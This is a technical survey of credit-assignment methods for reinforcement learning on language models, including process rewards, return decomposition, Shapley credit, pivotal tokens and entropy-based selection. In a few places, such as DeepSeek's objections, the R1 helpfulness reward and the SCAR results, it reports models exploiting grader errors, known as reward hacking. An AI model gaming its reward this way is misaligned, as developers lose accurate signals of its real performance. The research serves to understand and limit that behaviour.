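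In reinforcement learning on MATH with 2B and 9B Gemma models, rewards from a trained predictor of the prover's advantages raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on the scores of a learned outcome model, the type of baseline also used in *Math-Shepherd*. The models reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many training iterations, but this count excludes the continuations needed to train the predictor. A 2B prover worked best for both model sizes, even though the models being trained soon surpassed it.

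### DeepSeek's objections and later graders

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs several research projects, lists the company's reasons. General reasoning has no obvious division into small steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model exploits the grader's errors, and keeping the grader up to date requires a retraining pipeline.

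How hard it is to define a step depends on what the score is for. Continuation methods can divide an answer almost anywhere, as SPO does, because they only need to measure the chance of success on each side of the cut. But a grader that checks correctness needs steps that can be right or wrong.

Steps became harder to judge with R1's style of reasoning, in which the model tries an approach, notices a mistake and turns back. Labels that mark everything after the first error as wrong, as in Uesato and colleagues' data, also penalize the correction. *Beyond the First Error* addresses such reflective solutions. The criteria for judging a step also depend on the field. *PRO-Step* (2026) grades answers that a model writes while searching through documents, where a step can be logically valid and still lack support in the retrieved passages. Its grader writes an explanation before each score, and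 the scores guide a tree search for pairs of better and worse steps to train on. For laboratory protocols in biology, *BioPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to judge every annotated step, name the type of error and give a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

The evidence so far supports DeepSeek on reward hacking, at least where a grader is the only source of reward. Cheng and colleagues could delay it but not prevent it. Rewards for whole answers can be hacked too. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a learned helpfulness reward that kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on a process reward model as the main reward, and uses a verifier to gate the step-level supervision it adds to GRPO.

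Retraining may be less urgent than DeepSeek feared. Setlur and colleagues kept their predictor fixed throughout training and still saw gains, though they expect updating the prover would increase them. New labels can also cost less than PRM800K's did. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses only a fifth of that dataset and adds solutions labeled only by outcome. It tests the grader in selection, search and reinforcement learning, the last of which Lightman and colleagues had left out.

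*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with program checks. Each operation the model can use declares the type of its input and output, and the training code checks every step against that declaration. This requires no step labels, and the model can't raise its score with persuasive wording. But the check only catches errors that violate the declaration. If a multiplication only has to return a whole number, a wrong whole number will also pass.

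## Dividing a final score among the parts of a sample

Attribution methods keep the final score and calculate how much each part of the sample contributed to it, so a developer who trusts the score for a whole answer needs no labels for its steps. They also add no new judgments to training, whereas a process reward model does, and the model being trained can exploit errors in those judgments. Like critics and continuations, though, attribution methods can't correct errors that don't affect the score.

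Many of these methods produce credits that add up to the score. This property is weak evidence of quality, because assigning the entire score to the first word would also satisfy it.

### Predicting the return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turned credit assignment into a prediction problem. Their method, return decomposition, trains a recurrent neural network on finished episodes to predict the total return from the sequence of states and actions. If $g_t$ is the network's prediction after step $t$, the step's credit is

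$$c_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

with $g_0 = 0$. Finished episodes and their returns go in, and a reward for each step comes out. The credits add up to the network's last prediction, so to preserve the actual return, the training code also has to distribute whatever error remains.

With ideal predictions, the expected credit is the difference between two successive action values, $Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. In text generation, this equals the true advantage for every token after the first, so the 78 in the multiplication example would get −0.72. The training code gives this credit as an immediate reward. The expected future reward after each step is then zero, so the learner can evaluate an action by averaging the rewards that directly follow it, without waiting for the end of the episode.

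Poor predictions slow learning but don't change which policies are best, because redistribution leaves each episode's total reward, and therefore every policy's expected return, unchanged. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than methods that use the full return, and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning and reward shaping. On Atari games it improved PPO's scores, most clearly where rewards came late.

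However, if the last state shows whether the task succeeded, the network may predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the actions that led to success. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". A correct final line in a mathematical answer causes the same problem, because it predicts the reward perfectly regardless of how the model reached it.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews later methods, which mostly differ in how they fit the step rewards. One uses least squares to fit rewards whose sum is as close as possible to the observed return, as in the proof by Jia and colleagues. Another spreads the return evenly over the steps. A third, a compromise between the two, fits the return from random subsets of the steps.

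### Credit from inside the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a reward model, which predicts the final score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which set how strongly each token's representation counts when the network combines them. The method averages the weights in the last layer and rescales them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the generated tokens sum to 1. Token $t$ then receives $\alpha_t R$, where $R$ is the final score. The shares add up to $R$ and require almost no extra computation, because the reward model computes the attention weights anyway.

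Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the score. A clumsy sentence in a good answer is rewarded along with the rest. A token can also get high attention without having raised the score.

Chan and colleagues compared three ways of paying out the same score, with the same PPO settings within each task. The table shows the average reward during training:

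| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | By attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly across tokens produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain without any information about which tokens mattered. Most of that gain must have come from giving rewards earlier, which made the critic's targets less noisy. A language model judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to those of ordinary PPO 69% of the time, but there was no such comparison with even spreading. The attention weights themselves showed a large benefit only on the film reviews.

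Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, used the reward model's score instead. A reward model normally reads the whole answer and computes its score from the internal representation of the last token. RED applies the same calculation at every token, which gives a score for each partial answer $y_{\le t}$ to the prompt $x$, and credits the token with the change:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

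The credits can be negative, and they add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. This is potential-based shaping with the partial score as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. (Zhang's survey describes RED as training a separate probe on the reward model, but the method needs no additional training.)

Scores for partial answers can be unreliable because the reward model was trained to score finished ones. It may give "The medicine is safe unless" a low score because the sentence breaks off, and the next few words then get credit for completing it.

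On the question-answering dataset Nectar, LLaMA-7B reached a reward-model score of 1.46 with ordinary PPO, −0.43 with PPO plus attention credit, and 3.48 with PPO plus RED. GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to the starting model's in 59.5% of cases and the starting model's in 20.5%. For ordinary PPO, the figures were 33.5% and 31.5%. On summaries with the same model, RED raised the reward-model score only from 0.218 to 0.222. Attention credit did worse than no redistribution in both tasks, which contradicts the results of Chan and colleagues.

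Li and colleagues also added random noise to each token's credit, up to the size of the variation in the credits, and adjusted the last token's credit to preserve the total. RED still beat ordinary PPO. This is another sign that rough credit can help simply because it arrives early, although noise of that size leaves some of the original credit information intact.

### Gradients of the reward model

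The reward model is differentiable, so one backward pass shows how a small change in each token's internal representation would change the score. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use this to decide how to distribute GRPO's update. (The same kind of gradient can be taken with respect to the pixels of an image.)

Their method, DATC, works with the policy's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into token probabilities. Let $g_t$ be the direction in which the logits at position $t$ would have to move to raise the score, and $k_t$ the direction that makes the sampled token more probable. Their inner product $d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$ is positive if making the token more probable should raise the score. With $A$ for the answer's GRPO advantage, $T$ for its number of tokens and $\tau$ for a temperature, each token gets

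$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T \,\text{softmax}_t(A d_t/\tau)$$

The weights on $A$ average 1, so the credits average to the answer's advantage. They don't add up to the score.

If an answer has three tokens, an advantage of +1 and values of $Ad_t/\tau$ of 1, 0 and −1, the tokens get credits of about +2.00, +0.73 and +0.27. The third token is still reinforced, although the gradient indicates that making it more probable would lower the score. DATC scales each token's update but never reverses its direction.

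$d_t$ also depends on how certain the model was. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and choosing the sampled one over the other raises the score by $\Delta$, as estimated from the gradient. If the model gave the sampled token probability $p$, then $d_t$ is proportional to $2p(1-p)^2\Delta$. This expression is $0.25\Delta$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.0002\Delta$ at $p = 0.99$.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with several kinds of credit, from the same starting point and with the same optimization settings. The last two columns give win rates against reference answers, in percent:

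| Credit | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

The shuffled run is the most informative because it tests whether DATC's benefit depends on which tokens get the large weights, which neither even spreading nor the noise test could show. The run kept the same weights within each answer but gave them to the wrong tokens, and the gain disappeared, so the benefit does depend on which tokens get the large weights.

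RED fell well below GRPO here, although it had clearly beaten PPO in its developers' experiments. The difference may come from the training algorithm or from how the two reward models score unfinished text, but no experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. DATC's advantage also varies. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 72.8% to 73.7%, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across its three runs. DATC added 6% to 9% to the GPU time.

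A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, but replacing a word is a large change. Arjona-Medina and colleagues rejected gradients for return decomposition for this reason. If an answer gives the same necessary warning twice, a small change to either warning may not affect the score, in which case both would get almost no credit.

### Shapley values and leave-one-out

Game theory offers a rule for dividing what a group earns together. Treat the segments of an answer as players, and let $v(S)$ be the score that a subset $S$ of the segments would earn alone. The Shapley value of segment $i$ is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the $N$ segments could arrive:

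$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose an answer has segments A, B and C. A and B together earn 0.8, B and C together earn 0.2, all three earn 1, and every other subset earns 0. In the order A, B, C, segment A adds nothing, B adds 0.8 and C adds 0.2. The six possible orders give:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
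| A, B, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The Shapley values add up to 1, the score of the full answer. Leave-one-out credit is simpler and measures how far the score falls when one segment is removed. Removing A leaves 0.2, removing B leaves 0 and removing C leaves 0.8, so the credits are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, which add up to 2.

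The leave-one-out credits add up to twice the score because the whole score in this example comes from pairs. A and B jointly produce 0.8, which is lost if either is missing, so leave-one-out credits the full 0.8 to each of them. It also counts the 0.2 from B and C twice. The Shapley value splits each pair's contribution equally, giving 0.4 to A, 0.1 to C and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 to B. When segments duplicate each other, leave-one-out gives too little credit instead of too much. If either of two segments alone is enough for a score of 1, removing one changes nothing, so both get 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

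Both rules are valid. Leave-one-out correctly predicts how removing a segment would change the score, and the Shapley value divides the total consistently among the segments. RED's reward model reads the segments in the order the model wrote them, so its credits correspond to the first row of the table if it scores the partial answers the same way.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as rewards for language models. It scores a subset of a sample's segments by leaving the positions of the other segments blank and passing the result to the reward model. An exact calculation for $N$ segments needs up to $2^N$ scores, or about a million for 20 segments. *SCAR* therefore groups tokens into phrases or sentences and uses Owen values, which add or remove neighbouring groups as blocks. This reduces the number of scores to the order of $N^2$.

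With PPO and five random seeds, the trained models reached these reward-model scores on test prompts:

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly explains little of the gain here. A language model judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those of ordinary PPO 61% of the time, and its answers to instructions 56% of the time. These gains are smaller than the jump in the summary score suggests, so part of that jump may reflect features the reward model scores highly rather than better summaries. The extra scoring also takes time. On summaries, with the same GPU hours, crediting each token separately did worse than attention credit and crediting phrases did better, though the comparison used one run per method.

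Cao and colleagues note that their method needs a reward model that can score incomplete text sensibly, which rules out checkers that read only the final answer. Suppose a correct solution to 17 × 24 ends with "340 + 68 = 408". A checker that looks for 408 accepts every subset of lines that includes this one and rejects the rest, so the last line has a Shapley value of 1 and the lines with the multiplications have 0. These values are accurate for the fixed text, but the model wrote 408 because it had first computed 340 and 68, and removing lines from a finished answer can't reveal that influence.

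### Credit that depends on later text

Cao et al. and Chan et al. both prove that their redistributed rewards preserve the best policy. The guarantee depends on summing the rewards over the whole answer. PPO instead credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that the token can't affect earlier rewards. This assumption holds for RED's credits, which each depend only on the text so far, but not for attention or Shapley credits, because a later segment can change the credit of an earlier one.

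Suppose the model has written an opening that scores 0 alone and can choose between two endings. The first ending scores 0.9 alone but only 0.5 with the opening. The second scores 0 alone but 1 with the opening. The Shapley value of the first ending is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, which leaves −0.2 for the opening. The second ending gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and so does the opening. In both cases the values sum to the score of the full answer, but PPO would credit the choice of ending with 0.7 or 0.5 and so favour the first ending, which gives the worse answer.

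Both methods allow mixing in some of the original reward at the end, which reduces this bias. SCAR's good results suggest that the bias is often small, though neither paper measures it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences between successive predictions partly because other attribution methods use information from later in the episode.

### Hindsight and counterfactuals for agents

An agent's success usually depends on an outside environment, so blanking out parts of a transcript reveals little about which action mattered. Hindsight credit assignment instead compares how probable an action was beforehand with how probable it is given the result. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

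$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

In the multiplication example, the model writes 78 in 20% of its attempts, but only 1.3% of successful attempts contain it. Dividing 1.3% by 20% gives 0.065, and multiplying that by 0.77, the value before the choice, gives the correct action value of 0.05.

The probability given success is hard to estimate because a long agent episode rarely passes through the same state twice. The original method trained an auxiliary model to estimate it. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that HCAPO, the method of *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), runs the agent's own language model over the episode again, with the outcome included in the input, to compute a credit for each step. Exact probabilities would give true action values, but the estimated credits need not add up to the score.

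The accuracy of the credit then depends on how well the model judges steps in hindsight. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* acknowledges that small models may give imprecise credit, and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from anything the agent sees while acting. A model that knows an episode succeeded may also find every step in it more plausible, including the lucky ones.

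Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In a team of language models, C3 replaces one message with others the agent could have sent at that point and runs the team onwards from each. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which presents C3, describes these as real continuations, whereas Zhang describes a language model imagining the alternative outcome. Running real continuations is possible when the transcript contains everything that determines what the team does next. The C3 paper says the method's estimates are then unbiased and need no trained critic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the computation required grows with the length of the transcript and the number of messages.

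*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to whole agents. It studies pairs in which one agent thinks about a mathematics problem and the other solves it. A shared reward lets an agent free-ride, since it gets the reward even if it contributed nothing. The paper's method, CCPO, compares the pair's result with the result when one agent is removed. If the pair solves 70% of problems and the solver alone solves 60%, the thinker's average credit is 0.1. This is leave-one-out again, so the agents' credits needn't add up to the joint score. CCPO often helped, especially on MATH500, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

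### When credit is a causal fact

A claim that turn 12 caused a failure is a claim about what would have happened with a different turn 12. Zhang defines the corresponding credit for a unit $u$ as

$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \,\big|\, \text{same state before } u\big]$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $a'$ is a reference action, and $\tau^{u \leftarrow a}$ is an episode in which the agent takes action $a$ at $u$. To measure this, an experimenter restores the state before the unit, runs the episode onwards from each action, and averages the difference in reward. Zhang shows that the average is an unbiased estimate if both branches use the same policy, time limit, reward and treatment of random events.

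Suppose a coding agent edits a file at turn 12. The experimenter restores the whole environment, including the files, to its state just before the edit, then runs 50 continuations with the edit and 50 with a typical alternative. If 20 succeed with the edit and 30 with the alternative, the edit's estimated effect on the success rate is −0.2, with a standard error of about 0.1. This result is experimental, but it holds only for that alternative and that way of continuing.

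Logs of past episodes provide weaker evidence. Zhang gives an example in which they leave even the sign of an action's effect undetermined. An agent sees one of two versions of a web page, equally often, and clicks left on the first and right on the second. It always succeeds. The log records the clicks and the successes but not the page version. Perhaps the right button works on both pages and the left button only on the first, so clicking right is better by ½ on average. Or perhaps the left button works on both and the right button only on the second, so clicking right is worse by ½. Both cases produce the same log, so no analysis of the log can determine which is true.

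The example works only if the log omits something that influenced the agent's choice. If the log contains everything the model read, and only random sampling decided between two actions, the choice was effectively randomized. The difference in average reward then measures the actions' average effect, even if the environment has hidden parts. Policy gradients rely on this too. In practice, though, a log seldom contains the same long history followed by each action.

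A language model's account of what would have happened is even weaker evidence, because it describes what the model predicts. Zhang also treats critics, process reward models and judges as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations. Proxies can improve training, as DATC and SCAR did, without establishing which word caused a good result.

A restarted text answer may not return to exactly its original state, partly because of rounding. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the tokens so far in its key-value cache. When the text is fed back, the model computes these results again, often for many tokens at once, which can change the order of additions. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can slightly change the probabilities, occasionally enough to change a token and everything after it. The state of the random number generator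 may differ too. Zhang cites work by Matteson (2026) showing that feeding back a text prefix can add noise of this kind to estimates of token credit.

Running the same branch repeatedly measures this noise. With 100 continuations per branch and a success rate of 50%, sampling alone gives the difference between two identical branches a standard deviation of about 0.07, and anything much beyond that comes from the replay. An effect no larger than the differences between identical branches can't be attributed to the token.

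## How concentrated the contributions are in generated text

Restarting a sample from one point measures how much the choice at that point mattered. Doing this at many points shows how influence is distributed over the sample. Several research groups have concluded that it is concentrated in a few units, and that replacing any of them would substantially change the expected outcome. A developer who could find these units with little compute could limit continuations and updates to them.

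Part of this conclusion follows from arithmetic alone. A token's true advantage averages zero given the text before it, so the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated. The sum of their squares therefore averages out to the variance of the reward. With a right-or-wrong reward and a starting value of $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)^2\Big] = p(1-p) \le 0.25$$

A token that changes the chance of success by 0.2 or more contributes at least 0.04 to this total. Answers can therefore contain at most 6.25 such tokens on average, whether they are 100 tokens long or 20,000, so these tokens are always rare in long answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few large jumps account for most of the total. An answer of 4,000 tokens could also get from 0.5 to its final reward in typical steps of 0.008, with no decisive token.

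### Jumps in the chance of success

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, a method for finding tokens that cause large jumps in the chance of success. It estimates that chance at both ends of a stretch of text by sampling continuations. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part until it has isolated single tokens. It can miss pivotal tokens when a rise and a fall within the same stretch cancel out.

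The report illustrates pivotal tokens with one MATH problem, which GPT-4o solved 31% of the time. The researchers estimated the success rate after every token by sampling 529 continuations. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.03, so the jumps of 0.2 or more that they marked are unlikely to be noise. The token "negative" made success likely, and a later "(a" put it at risk again. The model had given these tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.12. Many other tokens in the solution were less probable than "negative" but were not pivotal.

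For training data, the developers searched only questions that the model solved 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in easier and harder questions. At a success rate of 5%, for example, an answer can contain on average at most 1.2 jumps of 0.2 in the probability of success. Many pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one example, multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn was as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied.

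Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, had earlier looked for a single critical token in each of 200 wrong answers, half to GSM8K problems and half to MATH problems. They sampled 64 continuations after every token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded and the success rate stayed below 5% for all later tokens. They found such a token in 199 of the 200 answers, but the definition nearly guarantees this. A wrong answer ends with almost no chance of success, so there is nearly always a first point where the chance reaches zero, even if it had been falling gradually.

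Their replacement test is better evidence. When they barred the critical token and had the model pick another, about 30% of continuations succeeded. In 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers, the critical token was different from the token that human annotators had marked as the error. On MATH, it came before the marked error in 56 answers and after it in 31. It can come earlier because a hopeless approach may contain no false statement at first, and later because the model sometimes recovers from a mistake.

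*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests tokens in correct answers instead. It replaces a token with each of the model's next most probable choices in turn, then continues by always taking the most likely token. The original token counts as critical only if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. A token fails this test if one alternative leads to a wrong answer but another still leads to a correct one, although its average effect could be large.

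### Resampling whole sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied longer reasoning in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, the model generated 100 continuations starting just after it and 100 starting just before it. From the second set, the researchers kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They measured how far the distributions of final answers diverged between the two sets.

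Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more influence on average than sentences that calculated or recalled a fact. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply there.

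An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer. By that measure, calculations mattered most, and sentence 13 appeared unimportant because the calculation it started hadn't happened yet. This is compatible with the resampling result. Once the model has chosen the conversion, it usually carries it out correctly, so resampling the calculation changes little. The 68 in the multiplication example received little credit for the same reason.

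These results are about kinds of sentence, and the influential kinds aren't rare, since planning and doubt make up about 30% of the sentences. The measure also counts a shift from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the reward unchanged. Individual spikes need a second run to confirm them, because with 100 continuations on each side, the largest of 144 differences in success rate could reach almost 0.2 by chance.

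The influential kinds also vary with the task and the prompt. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied this analysis to logic problems whose premises contradict common knowledge and found that recalled facts and expressions of doubt had the most influence. When the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, plans and calculations had the most influence instead.

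### Training on the most uncertain tokens

Restarting at every token costs too much for routine training, so several methods use the model's uncertainty as a substitute. The entropy of the next-token distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when the probability is evenly split between two tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it on more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for competition problems. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.67. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas tended to have low entropy.

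The researchers then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One run updated all tokens, and the other updated only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | All tokens | Top fifth | Gain | Gain on AIME 2025 | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 37% |
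| 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 | +4.8 | 61% |
| 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 | +11.0 | 24% |

A fifth of the tokens was enough for training, and updating only the other four-fifths made the 8B model much worse. The first result is less surprising given that the model gave half the tokens a probability close to 1, and such tokens hardly affect training.

The improvement in the larger models is more surprising, and its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that these models explored more, since their entropy stayed higher during training. Their answers also became longer, which may have helped on hard problems. The 32B model's 11-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about three of the competition's 30 problems, and the model gained only 0.5 points on MATH500.

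Three models from one family are also weak evidence that the benefit grows with size. Guo and colleagues saw a large gain from a similar restriction with a model of only 1.1B parameters. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with the top fifth, but both of its scores were so low that the researchers consider the result less convincing. The 8B model among the original three did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, so a fifth isn't a natural boundary. Because every retained token in an answer still gets the same advantage, the experiment can't show which of them contributed to the reward.

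Later, *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) found entropy-based credit less reliable. An entropy-based method it tested scored higher than GRPO on average but lower on MATH500 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That method uses entropy to adjust the tokens' advantages, so the result isn't a failed replication of the 80/20 experiment. The paper also proposes a competing method.

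### Planning phrases and agent actions

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens by their function. It collects short phrases from successful solutions, groups those with similar meanings and keeps the groups that occur in the most solutions. Tokens in phrases such as "let's try a different approach" count as planning tokens. The paper's method, HICRA, changes the advantage $A$ of a planning token to $A + 0.2|A|$, so the token gets 20% more credit in a right answer and 20% less blame in a wrong one.

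Besides concentrating credit on planning phrases, HICRA encourages them whether or not they help. Suppose half the answers are right, with advantages of +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. A planning phrase that doesn't affect whether the answer is right averages zero credit under GRPO but +0.1 under HICRA.

HICRA beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points across six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.1 with an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and 0.5 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although with Llama it scored below GRPO on two of the six. (The paper reports a gain of 5.4 on AIME 2024 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but its scores of 68.5 and 73.1 differ by 4.6.) Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others may just be places where the wording varies.

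In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured importance directly before turning to entropy, using an agent that answers questions by searching for and reading documents. On 70 randomly chosen tasks, they resampled the action at each of 294 states and had the agent continue by always taking the most likely token. They defined a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the resulting rewards. It was almost zero for more than half of the states and above 0.4 for about 10%. With a right-or-wrong reward, a value above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success.

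Ten percent of 294 states is about 29, or fewer than one for every two tasks. A random selection of tasks probably includes some that the agent always or never solves, and no state in those tasks can be critical. The share of critical states would probably be higher on tasks of medium difficulty, like those in *Thought Anchors*.

Critical states tended to have higher entropy over possible actions than uncritical ones, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The reported effect size, a Cliff's δ of 0.42, means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

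CARL, the training method, samples additional actions where entropy is high relative to the number of actions already tried. It credits each action with the change in estimated value and doesn't update actions for which it sampled no alternative. Its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.7 points above GRPO's with a 3B model and 2.2 points above with a 7B model. With a 4B reasoning model and up to 32 actions per task, it gained 1.8 points while updating 72% fewer actions, although it had to generate more of them. Variants of the 4B run, with at most 10 actions, show where the benefit comes from:

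| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 |
| CARL | 58.4 |
| CARL, updating all actions | 57.5 |
| CARL, branching at random states | 56.2 |
| CARL, with the final reward as credit | 52.9 |

Leaving out the supposedly uncritical actions added 0.9 points. Choosing branches by entropy added 2.2 points, so entropy was useful here despite the overlap. Replacing the estimated credit with the final reward had the largest effect of the three, lowering performance by 5.5 points, so accurate credit is still needed even when promising states are found.

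### What entropy and resampling miss

Entropy shows where the model has a choice, but not whether the choice matters. Suppose the model picks one of two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and they lead to success with probabilities $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The standard deviation of the value after the choice is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;|Q_1-Q_2|$$

Entropy depends only on $p$. If the model is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "hence", its entropy is 1.10, but the choice has no effect on the answer. In the multiplication example, the choice between 68 (80%) and 78 (20%) has a standard deviation of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its entropy is 0.50, which is too low for the top fifth in the Qwen3-8B sample. Training only on the top fifth would therefore leave out the one token that caused the failure.

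A confident mistake is even harder to find. If the model always wrote 78, both the entropy and the advantage would be zero. Replacing it with 68 would still raise the chance of success from 5% to 95%, but an experimenter would have to force the 68 because the model never writes it. Low entropy is a good reason to skip a token during training, since the model won't sample an alternative there, but it doesn't show that the token is right.

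Resampling also understates the importance of redundant steps. If a model always checks its multiplication, a slip in the first calculation rarely changes the result, and resampling the check changes little when the calculation was right. Both steps look unimportant, although a model that did both carelessly would often fail. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle sentences that several earlier paths would have led to anyway.

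The effect of one choice can also depend on another. Suppose the model picks at random whether to express a time in hours or minutes, and later picks at random between a formula for hours and one for minutes. The answer is right only if the two match. The chance of success is still 0.5 after the first choice, so that choice gets no credit, and the second gets +0.5 or −0.5. But changing either choice alone in the finished answer would reverse the result.

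The apparent concentration also depends on the size of the unit. If the starting value is 0.5 and the changes in value are spread evenly over a sample, the typical change is 0.008 per token in an answer of 4,208 tokens, 0.04 per sentence if the answer has 144 sentences, and 0.22 per turn for an agent that takes five turns. If a change of 0.2 counts as decisive, no tokens would be decisive but most turns would be, even though the influence is equally even in all three cases.

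Some scoring methods create concentration themselves. For example, if ten steps have scores of 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.59, a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 gives the top step 63% of the weight, although its score is only 0.01 higher than the next one. Such concentration is mostly due to the low temperature.

### Checkable answers and matters of tone

In mathematics and question answering, resampling experiments indicate that when a model solves a problem only some of the time, a few choices can greatly change its chance of success, while many others hardly matter. The evidence doesn't establish a fixed share of decisive tokens, and entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens are decisive.

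All these experiments measured influence on answers that could be checked by a program or against a reference. Style and tone are probably different. If a score is the average politeness of 50 sentences, rewriting one sentence can change the score by at most a fiftieth of the scale. Broadcasting should do less harm there, because no single sentence accounts for most of the score. But an early choice can still have a large effect by changing what follows. Opening a letter with "Hey" may make every later sentence more casual, so resampling the greeting and everything after it would change the score far more than editing only the greeting.

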